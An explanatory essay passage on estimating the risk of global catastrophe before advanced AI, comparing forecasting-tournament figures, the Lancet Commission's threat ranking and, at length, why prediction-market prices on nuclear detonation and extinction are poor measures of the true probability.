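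The risk from climate change depends on how bad the worst cases could get. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, considers it likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.5 °C to 4 °C. In one model, low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, which adds another 8 °C. That concentration is about three times today's, and at the current rate of increase it would take much longer than a few decades to reach.

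Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have hardly explored the worst cases, and that warming could make other threats worse. These views are compatible, because deaths from heat and failed harvests would probably be spread over too many years to count as a global catastrophe as defined here, but could still make wars more likely.

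### The tournament's totals, with AI taken out

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. The first three rows of the table give median forecasts for 2100. The last two rows are calculated from those forecasts, on the assumption that the causes are independent.

| Global catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
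|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Any cause except AI | 7% | 9% |
| Any cause except AI and nuclear weapons | 3% | 1% |

The totals in the first row include catastrophes caused by advanced AI, so they are too high for the period before it exists. Dividing the chance of avoiding every catastrophe by the chance of avoiding one caused by AI removes that part. For the superforecasters this is 0.91 ÷ 0.979, or 0.93, which leaves a 7% risk. For the experts it is 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 0.91, which leaves 9%. Most of the disagreement between the two groups was about AI. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the remaining risk is 0.09% a year for the superforecasters and 0.12% for the experts, or roughly 1% a decade.

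This correction may remove too much, because someone could use a weaker AI system to design a virus before advanced AI exists. It may also remove too little if participants expected advanced AI well before 2100 and thought it would make biological weapons easier to build. Part of the remaining 7% or 9% would then be risk from the years after advanced AI arrives.

The last row is even rougher. The experts' 1% mixes answers from different people, because AI specialists gave the AI figure, nuclear specialists gave the nuclear figure and experts in all fields gave the total. The superforecasters' 3% is a little more meaningful. It amounts to 0.04% a year for pandemics, climate change, eruptions and everything else, slightly less than their 0.05% for nuclear weapons.

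### What the Lancet Commission measured

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a comparison of 17 threats to human health between 2025 and 2100. The threats include nuclear war and malicious AI, but also obesity, smoking and poor education.

The Commission compared threats using disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, it measured the difference in DALYs between a plausible best course of events and a plausible worst one, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives many of the results.

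| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of DALYs |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

For comparison, the figure for COVID-19 is about half a billion. The climate figure is the difference between 1.8 °C and 4.4 °C of warming, and it leaves out drought and displacement. Obesity ranks first because it already harms very many people every year, but it would not stop people from building AI. The ranking is therefore useful for health policy but almost irrelevant to estimating the chance of collapse.

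The figures for nuclear conflict and AI already take probability into account, so readers cannot work out the probability from them. The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid 133 million deaths. A 2.7% chance of a war that kills five billion people would give that figure, and so would a 16% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity.

The Commission describes nuclear conflict and malicious AI as having "extinction potential". *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Commission relied on existing forecasts for the odds. These come from the same 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI-driven extinction by 2100 a 0.4% chance and AI specialists gave it 3%, so the Commission's report doesn't independently confirm the tournament's figures. "Extinction potential" means that extinction this century is possible, a "non-zero risk" in co-chair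 Natalia Kanem's words, but not that it is likely or that most nuclear wars would cause it. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes the Commission describing the probability of catastrophe as "much less than one", which could mean 10% or 0.001%.

The Commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off the list because an impact or eruption is so unlikely this century. According to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, it left out mirror life because nobody has created it yet, which makes it too early to quantify the danger. Its absence from the list is therefore not evidence that the risk is small. "Malicious AI" is a broad category that covers both people using AI to make biological weapons, which could happen before advanced AI, and humans losing control of a very capable system, which mostly could not.

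### Combining the causes

Dockrill warns against adding up the Commission's figures, because the same person can lose the same healthy years to more than one threat. Adding probabilities causes a similar problem, because a future with two catastrophes counts twice. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance of avoiding them all:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − Π(1 − p) for short

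Suppose that over 20 years nuclear war, a natural pandemic and an engineered pandemic each have a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. The nuclear figure roughly matches the superforecasters' estimate, the natural pandemic figure roughly matches the record since the Roman Empire, and the engineered pandemic figure is invented. Add a 0.03% chance of a Toba-sized eruption and a 0.0002% chance of a large asteroid impact, assuming that either would certainly kill that many. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 3.00%, and adding the figures gives 3.03%. Adding is accurate enough for risks this small, but five independent risks of 20% each would add up to 100%, when the chance of at least one is 67%.

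Independence is a bigger assumption. A nuclear war could wreck hospitals and laboratories, or lead a desperate government to release a biological weapon. Suppose that nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each still have a 1% chance, but half of the pandemics happen in futures with a nuclear war. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1.5%, so the plain sum of 2% is too high. The chance of both is 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% it would be if they were independent. The sum doesn't show this increase, even though civilisation would find it hardest to recover from both disasters together.

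The sum can also be too low. If someone estimates the 1% for a pandemic while imagining a peaceful world, the figure leaves out the extra pandemics that wars would cause. The sum also leaves out disasters that reach the threshold for a global catastrophe only in combination, such as a war that killed 6% of humanity followed by a pandemic that killed another 5%. Something similar seems to have happened 66 million years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the asteroid that struck then hit a world already under stress from enormous lava flows in India.

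Separate forecasts for each cause can easily miss such combinations, which a single forecast of catastrophe from any cause should include. The tournament's total with AI removed, about 0.1% a year, is therefore a better starting point than a sum of separate estimates.

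## What prediction markets have said about nuclear war

Prediction markets have sometimes given much higher probabilities than the tournament's 0.1% a year. On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Polymarket posted on X that its traders gave a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation that year. Critics accused the exchange of making money from a possible nuclear attack, and within hours it deleted the post and withdrew the market.

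The 22% was not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. Interpreting it requires knowing what the contract's rules counted, how long the contract ran, how much trading set the price, and what it cost traders to keep their money in the contract until it ended.

### The contract and its earlier versions

The market was titled "Nuclear weapon detonation by…?" and had deadlines of 31 March, 30 June and the end of 2026. According to HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, trading had passed $838,000 before Polymarket withdrew the market. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) gives at least $650,000, based on a saved copy of the page. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* describes the market as open for only a few hours, but its rules covered detonations from 17 December 2025, so it had probably been open for more than two months.

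Polymarket had run similar contracts before. The 2023 figure in the table comes from HODL FM. For 2025, the table also uses two pages of trading data: Orrery's *Nuclear weapon detonation in 2025?* and Struct's *will a nuclear weapon detonate by june 30 2025*.

| Period covered | Amount traded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nearly $700,000 | No detonation |
| December 2024 to June 2025 | $1 million | No detonation |
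| 2025 | $1.7 million (HODL FM) or $2.9 million (Orrery) | No detonation |
| 17 December 2025 to the end of 2026, three deadlines | $838,000 | Withdrawn in March 2026 |

### A test explosion counted

Struct's *nuclear weapon detonation by december 31* reproduces the rules for the last of the three deadlines. Any detonation of a nuclear weapon, on Earth or in space, counted as a Yes. The rules explicitly included tests and accidents, so an underground test that killed nobody would have paid out the same as a nuclear war. They excluded weapons that failed to detonate and dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

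Both 2025 versions also counted tests. Polymarket used the same wording in another 2025 contract, but bundled a nuclear detonation with three other events, including a nuclear deal between the United States and Iran, so readers can infer even less about nuclear risk from its price.

Tests are much more common than attacks. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in five of the 27 years from 1999 to 2025 (2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2017). By Laplace's rule, that record gives a 6/29, or 21%, chance of a test in a given year, and about 18% for the ten months that remained in March 2026. A trader could therefore have paid 18 cents for a Yes share while believing that nobody would use a nuclear weapon in war.

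Starting the count after North Korea's last test gives a rate of 10% a year. In October 2025, however, President Trump called for new American nuclear tests, which was a reason to estimate a higher chance than the historical rate.

If tests and attacks are independent, with probabilities *t* and *u*, and accidents are rare enough to ignore, the price should be

1 − (1 − t)(1 − u) = 0.22

If the chance of a test is 20%, the price implies a 2.5% chance of an attack. If the chance of a test is 15%, the implied chance of an attack is about 8%, and if it is 22%, the implied chance is zero. Nobody knows the chance of a test to within a few percentage points, so we can't work out the chance of nuclear use from the price. An attack could also fall far short of a global catastrophe. If one attack in eight kills a tenth of humanity, as the superforecasters' figures suggest, a 2.5% chance of an attack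 means about a 0.3% chance of that many deaths.

Two contracts that seem to be about the same event can also pay out differently because of their rules. In early 2026, both Polymarket and Kalshi, an American exchange, had contracts on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. After the strikes killed Khamenei, Polymarket's contract paid Yes holders in full. Kalshi's had a "death carveout", which meant it would settle at the last traded price if he left office solely by dying. Many of Kalshi's traders were furious, and the company spent about $2.2 million reimbursing fees and covering losses. Because of the carveout, Kalshi's price did not measure the overall chance that Khamenei would lose power.

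### The deadline and the money behind the price

On 3 March there were about ten months left, so 22% corresponds to a yearly chance of 26%. If that were the chance of a nuclear attack each year, the chance of at least one in the next decade would be 95%. This is another sign that traders were mostly pricing something other than a nuclear attack.

The trading behind the 22% was also smaller than the $838,000 total suggests, because that total covers all three deadlines and the 22% comes only from the last. Struct reports $139,000 of trading on that deadline, by 365 traders in 1,805 transactions averaging $77. HODL FM reports $529 million for Polymarket's largest contract on an American strike on Iran, almost 4,000 times as much.

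Volume counts the same dollar each time it changes hands, so it doesn't show how easily one person could move the price. That depends on depth, the number of shares on offer to buy or sell near the current price. Suppose sellers offer 5,000 Yes shares at between 22 and 25 cents. Someone could buy them all for less than $1,250 and push the price up to 25 cents, while in a deeper market the same purchase would hardly move it.

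Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. A market where buyers offer 18 cents and sellers want 26 will show 22%, even if nobody has traded at 22 cents. Small markets can be accurate, but traders have little reason to research them carefully because correcting a wrong price earns them little money.

### What tied-up money does to a price

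Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 0.5% chance of happening within a year, and a Yes share that pays $1 if it happens costs 3 cents. Since the share is worth half a cent, a trader who sells it expects to make 2.5 cents. But selling Yes at 3 cents is equivalent to buying No at 97 cents, and the exchange holds that money until the contract ends.

The No share pays a dollar with a probability of 99.5%, so its expected payout is 0.995. Putting the same money in an account that pays 4% would yield 1.04 × (1 − *p*). Selling Yes is better only if

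0.995 > 1.04 × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 0.995/1.04 ≈ 4.3%

At 3 cents, a seller would expect to earn less than the account pays. Buying Yes is worthwhile only below about 0.48 cents, so people who believe the chance is 0.5% have no reason to trade between 0.48 and 4.3 cents. In that range, a few enthusiasts or people betting for fun can hold the price up. Sellers will step in only above 4.3 cents, but the price can be lower if nobody wants to buy.

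The problem gets much worse with time. The table keeps the annual risk at 0.5% and the interest rate at 4%.

| Length of contract | True chance | Lowest price at which selling pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 19.8% |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 35.7% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 58.7% |

A ten-year contract could trade at 30% even if every trader thought the true chance was 5%. This seriously limits the use of markets to estimate whether a catastrophe will come before advanced AI, because the contract might have to run for decades. These calculations also assume that winners can collect and use their payouts, which is doubtful after a large nuclear war.

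The clearest example is Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, on which a Yes share cost about 3 cents that March. Eric Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) suggests that some buyers were betting that holders of No would later want their cash back for other bets, which would push up the price of Yes. Buying No at 97 cents earned 3.1% over the remaining nine months, or 4.1% a year. Short-term American government debt paid about the same annual rate, so a price of 3% was compatible with a probability of zero.

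Exchanges can remove much of this distortion by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi started doing so in 2024, and in 2025 Polymarket began paying 4% a year on positions in selected long-running markets. If the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere, they lose nothing by tying up their money, and selling is profitable at any price above 0.5%. Traders still face the risk that the exchange fails, settles the contract wrongly or withdraws it. A 1% chance of losing the money in one of these ways adds about a percentage point to the price a seller needs.

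Tied-up money accounts for only a few of the 22 percentage points in the nuclear contract's price. Suppose the chance of a test was 18% and the chance of an attack was zero. Over ten months at 4% interest, selling Yes would have been profitable only at a price above about 21 cents (1 − 0.82/1.033). The base rate of tests and the cost of tied-up money can therefore explain almost the whole price, even if the chance of nuclear war was zero.

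### Long-shot bias

Another reason cheap contracts tend to be overpriced is what economists call the favourite-longshot bias. In horse races, gamblers have long lost more on outsiders than on favourites. People may overestimate small probabilities or enjoy a small bet with a large prize.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost around 60% of their money on average. At that rate, a 5-cent contract pays out about 2% of the time. Buyers of expensive contracts made a small profit. Most Kalshi contracts end too soon for lost interest to matter much, so the pattern seems to be separate from the effect of lost interest.

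A price of a few cents on a nuclear attack is more likely to be too high than too low, at least before considering whether winners could spend the money. But it would be wrong to cut every nuclear price by 60%, because the Kalshi data contain no nuclear wars and the size of the bias could differ by subject. The bias is also less relevant to a price of 22% than to one of 5%.

### Markets and forecasters in autumn 2022

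Market prices are easier to judge alongside forecasts made at the same time. Two markets and two groups of forecasters gave estimates in autumn 2022, when fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine was at its height. Hypermind is another prediction market, and Good Judgment is a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research. The last column assumes a constant rate.

| Source | Period | Chance of nuclear use | Equivalent for two months |
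|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Two months | 6% | 6% |
| Hypermind | Two months | 11% | 11% |
| Good Judgment | One year | 5% | 0.9% |
| Samotsvety | One year | 16% | 2.9% |

Assuming a constant rate of risk, the markets implied a probability between two and thirteen times the forecasters'. But the rate probably wasn't constant, because Russia was losing ground quickly that autumn, and a forecaster could reasonably have put most of the year's risk in the first few weeks. If all of Samotsvety's 16% fell in the first two months, it would be higher than either market price.

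Good Judgment's figure is harder to reconcile with the markets. Both market prices were above 5%, and an event can't be more likely within two months than within a year that includes them. Either the traders and forecasters disagreed, or they were answering different questions. Samotsvety's forecast was for Russian use in Ukraine. A contract might also pay out for a warning shot over the Black Sea or a test in the Arctic, both plausible first steps for Russia.

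Prices on the two markets also differed. If the rules had been identical and anyone could have traded freely on both, a trader could have bought Yes on Polymarket for 6 cents and No on Hypermind for 89 cents. One of the two contracts would have been certain to pay a dollar, giving the trader a profit of 5 cents on 95 within two months. The gap suggests that the rules differed or that few people could trade on both.

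Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon in those two months or in the year that followed. As with the Lugar survey, this outcome is only weak evidence about which estimates were better. Someone who had thought Good Judgment and Samotsvety equally credible should afterwards favour Good Judgment by 53% to 47%. For Polymarket and Hypermind, the same comparison gives 51% to 49%. Long-shot bias could plausibly have made the market estimates too high, but the outcome doesn't show that it did. Tied-up money explains less than one percentage point over two months.

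### Bets on secret war plans

Market prices might still reflect information that forecasters lack, because people with secret information can trade on it. The strongest evidence comes from the war with Iran. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses public cryptocurrency transactions, found six accounts that together made $1.2 million by betting on an American strike. Most were funded within the previous 24 hours, bet specifically on 28 February, and bought Yes a few hours before the attack. HODL FM also cites a New York Times analysis that found more than 150 accounts making four-figure bets on a strike by the following day, with a late surge worth about $855,000.

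Later analyses support the same conclusion. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, report a major spike in bets an hour before the strikes began. Francis (2026), in *Prediction Market Odds*, reports that large bets on unlikely military events won 52% of the time on Polymarket. If the prices had been accurate, bets on outcomes with less than even odds should have won less than half the time, and bets on long shots far less often.

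Some of this could be luck or good guesswork. Many people expected a strike on Iran, and a list of accounts that guessed the date correctly leaves out those that guessed wrong. The 52% is also less impressive if many of the winning bets were on the same few attacks, since those bets win or lose together. New accounts that bet everything on the right day are harder to explain that way. Israeli authorities have charged two people with using classified military intelligence to bet on the 12-day war with Iran in 2025. Prices probably do reflect secret information about planned strikes, at least shortly before they happen. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, treats this as a danger in itself, because the enemy can watch the prices too.

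Insider information in market prices helps estimate nuclear risk mainly over short periods. If insiders would visibly move the price before half of all planned nuclear attacks, a flat price today would roughly halve the estimated chance of a planned attack tomorrow. It would barely change the estimate for next year, because insiders can't trade on plans that haven't been made yet.

Nobody plans an accidental war, so insiders have no advance knowledge of it to trade on. The officers who saw the Norwegian rocket on their screens in 1995 didn't know about it a day earlier, and if a president has half an hour to respond to an alarm, a market has no time to react. Much the same is true of a crisis that escalates step by step against everyone's intentions. The professional forecasters Metaculus asked in 2022 considered an accident or false alarm the most likely route to full-scale nuclear war.

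Insiders can also make prices less accurate on days when they aren't trading. Someone who offers to sell Yes shares at 2 cents will sell most of them when a buyer has inside information. To make up for those losses, sellers have to charge more than the event's probability would justify, whoever is buying. This raises the price of war contracts, as do long-shot bias and tied-up money.

### What American law allows

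American law has discouraged war contracts since 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the CFTC went further with a rule, *Review of event contracts based upon certain excluded commodities* (eCFR), that bars registered exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" war. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said in February 2026 that "regulated prediction markets are not allowed to do war markets."

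Whether Congress authorised such a general ban is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC proposed in 2024 to declare all contracts in the listed categories against the public interest. Under new leadership, it withdrew that proposal in February 2026. In June it proposed to judge each contract separately, but called contracts on war "highly likely" to fail.

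The CFTC has approved a final rule along these lines. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that the agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war. A review must begin within 10 days of listing. The agency sends the exchange its written concerns by day 15, and the exchange can propose changes or safeguards by day 30. Staff may send the commissioners a recommendation by day 60, the exchange can respond by day 70, and the Commission may issue a final order by day 90. If it issues no order by the end of the review, the contract can stay on the market.

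The rule takes effect 60 days after it is published in the Federal Register, so the 2011 ban will remain in force until at least February 2027. After that, a contract will count as involving war if its settlement depends on something that happens in a war. A contract on nuclear tests alone might therefore fall outside the war category, but one on nuclear attacks almost certainly would not.

In its June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC argued that prices on these exchanges give the public useful information about the probability of events. But the factors it will weigh against a contract include manipulation, unclear settlement and the misuse of confidential information. The Iran bets show that such misuse is a problem for war contracts. Judging by the contracts so far, the public would lose some information, but not much, if nobody could trade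 on nuclear war. A contract that excluded nuclear tests and paid interest would be more informative, but an American exchange would struggle to get it approved.

These rules apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC. Polymarket runs its main exchange outside that system, and a notice on its *Nobel Peace Prize Winner 2026* page says American visitors can't trade there and directs them to a separate American site. Blocking war contracts in the United States may therefore move the trading abroad rather than end it, a risk the CFTC's June proposal listed among the things to consider.

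### War contracts after the withdrawal

Polymarket continued to offer contracts on war and nuclear weapons after March 2026. In early June, traders gave Russia about a 1% chance of testing a nuclear weapon by the end of that month. That contract had attracted $4.58 million, 33 times as much as the contract on any nuclear detonation by the end of 2026.

A price this low is hard to convert into a yearly risk. A 1% chance over the remaining three weeks corresponds to 16% a year, but the displayed 1% could be 0.6% rounded up, which corresponds to 10%. Long-shot bias could easily account for much of the rest. The price suggests that traders didn't think a Russian test was imminent, and this contract covers only one of the events that the withdrawn contract had combined.

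In October 2026, a contract on an American invasion of Iran was still trading. Francis (2026), in *US Iran Polymarket Odds*, reports that one trader had bet $16,000 on an invasion. Invading a country without nuclear weapons is at most an early step towards nuclear war, so deriving a nuclear risk from the contract's price would require the same uncertain estimates of escalation as the pathway models.

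## Why a market cannot price the end of the world, and what might be used instead

Clearer rules, more traders and interest on deposits would fix much of what was wrong with Polymarket's nuclear contracts, but not the problem with the payout. Someone who correctly bets on a very large nuclear war may be dead when the contract pays, or alive with dollars that buy nothing. People will therefore pay less for the bet than the probability of war would otherwise justify.

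### What a trader will pay

Suppose a Yes share costs *c* dollars and pays one dollar if a catastrophe happens, which a trader thinks has probability *p*. Let *s* be the value of a dollar after the catastrophe as a fraction of its value today. This fraction depends on whether the trader survives, whether the payment arrives and what money can still buy. Assume money the trader didn't bet would lose value in the same way.

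If the catastrophe happens, the buyer gains 1 − *c* dollars, each worth only *s*. If it doesn't, the buyer loses *c*. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average result, breaks even when these balance:

p × s × (1 − c) = (1 − p) × c, so c = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

With a 10% chance of catastrophe and *s* = 0.5, the break-even price is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 cents. With *s* = 0, it is zero. Sellers face the same calculation with the signs reversed, so if everyone agrees about *p* and *s*, the price settles at the break-even level however many people trade.

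The table applies the formula to the ladder of events. The true probability is 10% in every row, and the values of *s* are guesses.

| Event | Value of a dollar afterwards (*s*) | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| One nuclear weapon used at sea | 1 | 10% |
| Ten million dead, far from the trader | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| A tenth of humanity dead | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Collapse | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Permanent halt | 0 | 0% |

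The odds implied by the price are the true odds multiplied by *s*, so anyone who knew *s* could divide by it to recover the true odds. But small values of *s* are very hard to estimate. A price of 1 cent means a true chance of 2% if *s* is 0.5, 9% if it is 0.1, and 50% if it is 0.01.

For milder disasters, *s* can be greater than 1. If a war makes people poorer but banks and exchanges still work, an extra dollar is worth more to them than before. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) distinguishes this case from extinction, after which no payment has any value to anyone. Because a contract's price depends on how much its payout would be worth to the holder after the event, a contract on extinction is worthless, while one on a limited nuclear war could be slightly overpriced.

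### Why the total error could go either way

The payout problem lowers prices, while tied-up money tends to raise them. Suppose a ten-year contract pays out on extinction, the true risk is 0.5% a year, or 4.9% over the decade, and a savings account pays 4% a year. Buyers should pay nothing for Yes, because they would not be alive to collect. Selling Yes is equivalent to buying No, which pays a dollar in ten years if humanity survives. Savings are also useful only if humanity survives, so the seller is comparing two ways to save. At 4% interest, 67.6 cents in savings grows to a dollar in ten years, so nobody should pay more than that for No or sell Yes for less than 32.4 cents.

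A careful trader has no reason to buy or sell at any price between zero and 32.4 cents, so the price depends on people who bet for fun or to make a point. It could be 2% or 20%, and neither would be evidence about the true probability of 4.9%.

If the exchange pays 4% interest on positions, sellers no longer need 32.4 cents to make up for lost interest, and they will sell at any price above zero. Paying interest is the usual remedy for overpriced long-term contracts, but it makes the price of this one fall to zero.

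### The same problem on Metaculus

Metaculus users earn points rather than money, but points are also useless after extinction. On the platform's question about human extinction by 2100, one user joked that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability, because that forecast earns the most points if humanity survives.

The joke is mathematically sound. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who values points after the event at a fraction *s* of their present value does best by entering *ps*/(*ps* + 1 − *p*), the same formula as for the market. With *s* = 0, the best entry is the lowest that Metaculus accepts, 0.1%. In practice this incentive is weak, because few of today's users will be alive in 2100 to benefit from their points. Even a slight desire to be accurate outweighs it, but the points also give users little reason to think hard about their forecasts.

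The broadest question in Metaculus's Ragnarök series on global catastrophes is *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, by Tamay (2018), which covers a fall within any five-year period. In August 2025, the community forecast from 398 forecasters was 35%, with a range from 10% to 60%. That is about 0.6% a year, and nearly four times the superforecasters' 9% in the 2022 tournament. Like the tournament's total, the Metaculus forecast includes catastrophes caused by AI.

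Other questions in the series are conditional. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The equivalent figures in August were 22% for AI, 1% for a climate disaster and 23.9% for other risks.

These answers don't fit together well. In September 2023, forecasts weighted by users' track records put the chance of nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.86%. The chance was 6.16% for AI, 1.52% each for engineered diseases and "other risks", and 0.62% for natural pandemics. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 12%, roughly a third of the 35% forecast on the broad question two years later. Nuclear war made up a little under a quarter of the 2023 total. If it made up the same share of the 35%, its chance would be about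 8%, nearly three times the direct forecast.

The forecasts for near-extinction have similar problems. In 2023, the direct forecast for a nuclear war that kills 95% of humanity was 0.06%, but a 2.86% chance of nuclear catastrophe and a 5% chance that it becomes that deadly imply 0.14%. For AI, the direct forecast of near-extinction was 3.39%, which implies that 55% of AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, whereas the conditional forecast was 22%. Different dates, forecasters and weighting explain some of these gaps. But the direct forecast is lower than the other forecasts imply for nuclear war and higher for AI, so the payout problem can't be the only cause.

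The separate question on complete extinction is only a weak check on the other forecasts, because any answer from the 0.1% minimum to about 8% would be consistent with them. If a catastrophe has at most a 23.9% chance of killing 95% of humanity, whatever its cause, then a 35% chance of catastrophe implies at most an 8.4% chance of near-extinction, and extinction must be less likely than that.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

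One proposed solution is to pay the person who expects disaster before it happens. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan sets out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. The world has not ended if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would still owe the money after a nuclear war that left a few survivors there.

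Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan sees the bet mainly as a wager that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates will stay below that. In a 2017 comment on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Sumner's objection is correct, and it means that the odds of such a bet can't measure the risk. If the probability of the end is *p*, Yudkowsky's expected repayment is $200 × (1 − *p*). If he borrowed the same $100 from a bank at a real rate of 4%, he would repay $167, also only if the world survives, for an expected cost of $167 × (1 − *p*). The bank is cheaper whether *p* is 1% or 99%. The probability cancels for Caplan too, because he can't collect winnings if the world ends. He would have happily accepted the same odds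 on the world ending from any cause.

Such a bet makes financial sense for a pessimist only if they want to spend more now and can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation at the start of 2030. Doubling in under four years is a real interest rate of at least 19% a year, so Colbourn presumably had reasons other than cheap credit. He calls the signalling value of a separate €10,000 bet "pretty important" in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*.

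A pessimist who spends the money may also be unable to repay the optimist in 2030. If the optimist demands $200 in collateral, the pessimist has less to spend than before the bet. Exchanges protect winners by holding collateral, so they could hardly offer these bets.

### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson suggested trading something that would become more valuable in a disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a refuge in a mine with years of food and power. It houses forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and opens every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. Each refuge has a matching holiday resort with its own tickets.

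Some tickets would be valid only after a particular event, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. The price of a resort ticket would then depend on the chance of that event, while the price of a refuge ticket would also depend on the chance that a disaster follows.

Suppose a resort stay is worth $1,000 and the conditional resort ticket sells for $20. Traders therefore think the event has a 2% chance. Suppose also that a stay in the refuge is worth $200 in normal times and $1 million to someone whose life it saves. If *d* is the chance that a disaster follows and the refuge saves the ticket holder, the refuge ticket should cost

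0.02 × ($200 + d × $1,000,000)

A price of $24 would imply *d* = 0.1%. But the same price would imply 0.01% if traders valued survival in a ruined world at $10 million, and 1% if they valued it at $100,000. Interpreting the ticket price doesn't require knowing what a dollar would be worth after the disaster, but it does require knowing how much traders value surviving it, which is equally unknown. Changes in price would be easier to interpret than the price itself, as long as traders' views about life after a disaster stayed the same.

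One commenter objected that the people in power would confiscate the tickets. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that ticket prices are useful if there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour the tickets. This answer works well for comparing two policies, because the same discount applies to both, but poorly for estimating a probability, because halving the chance of admission halves the value of the protection. The market would also need subsidies, and *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that tickets are relevant only to disasters where shelters help and people have time to reach them.

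*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* raises the broader problem that people who bet rationally on an extreme disaster make money only if it happens. At a true risk of 0.1% a year, someone who bought fairly priced tickets every year would lose money in 99% of decades. Markets normally become more accurate as good forecasters gain money and bad ones lose it, but here the losses look the same for both. A ticket holder could sell at a profit during a crisis, but that rewards predicting fear as much as predicting disaster.

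### Betting on milder or earlier events

A market can avoid the payout problem by covering an event that leaves traders alive and money usable. For example, a one-year contract on nuclear attacks, excluding tests and paying interest, might trade at 1%. If one attack in eight escalated into a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of that catastrophe would be about 0.13%. If the proportion were between one in thirty and one in three, the chance would be between 0.03% and 0.33%. The market price would give only the chance of an attack, for which there is already some historical evidence, and people would still have to guess how far the war would escalate.

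*Bets on an Extreme Future* also describes betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. A contract could pay out in January 2030 based on an expert panel's estimate of the chance of collapse by 2050. If the panel's median estimate is 4%, the contract pays 4 cents, and traders don't have to survive a collapse in the 2040s to collect. But traders would be predicting the panel's opinion, so if they expected it to be too optimistic, they would make money by matching its estimate instead of using their own. The contract also leaves out any collapse before 2030, which matters a lot if advanced AI might arrive within a few years.

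### Scoring forecasters against each other

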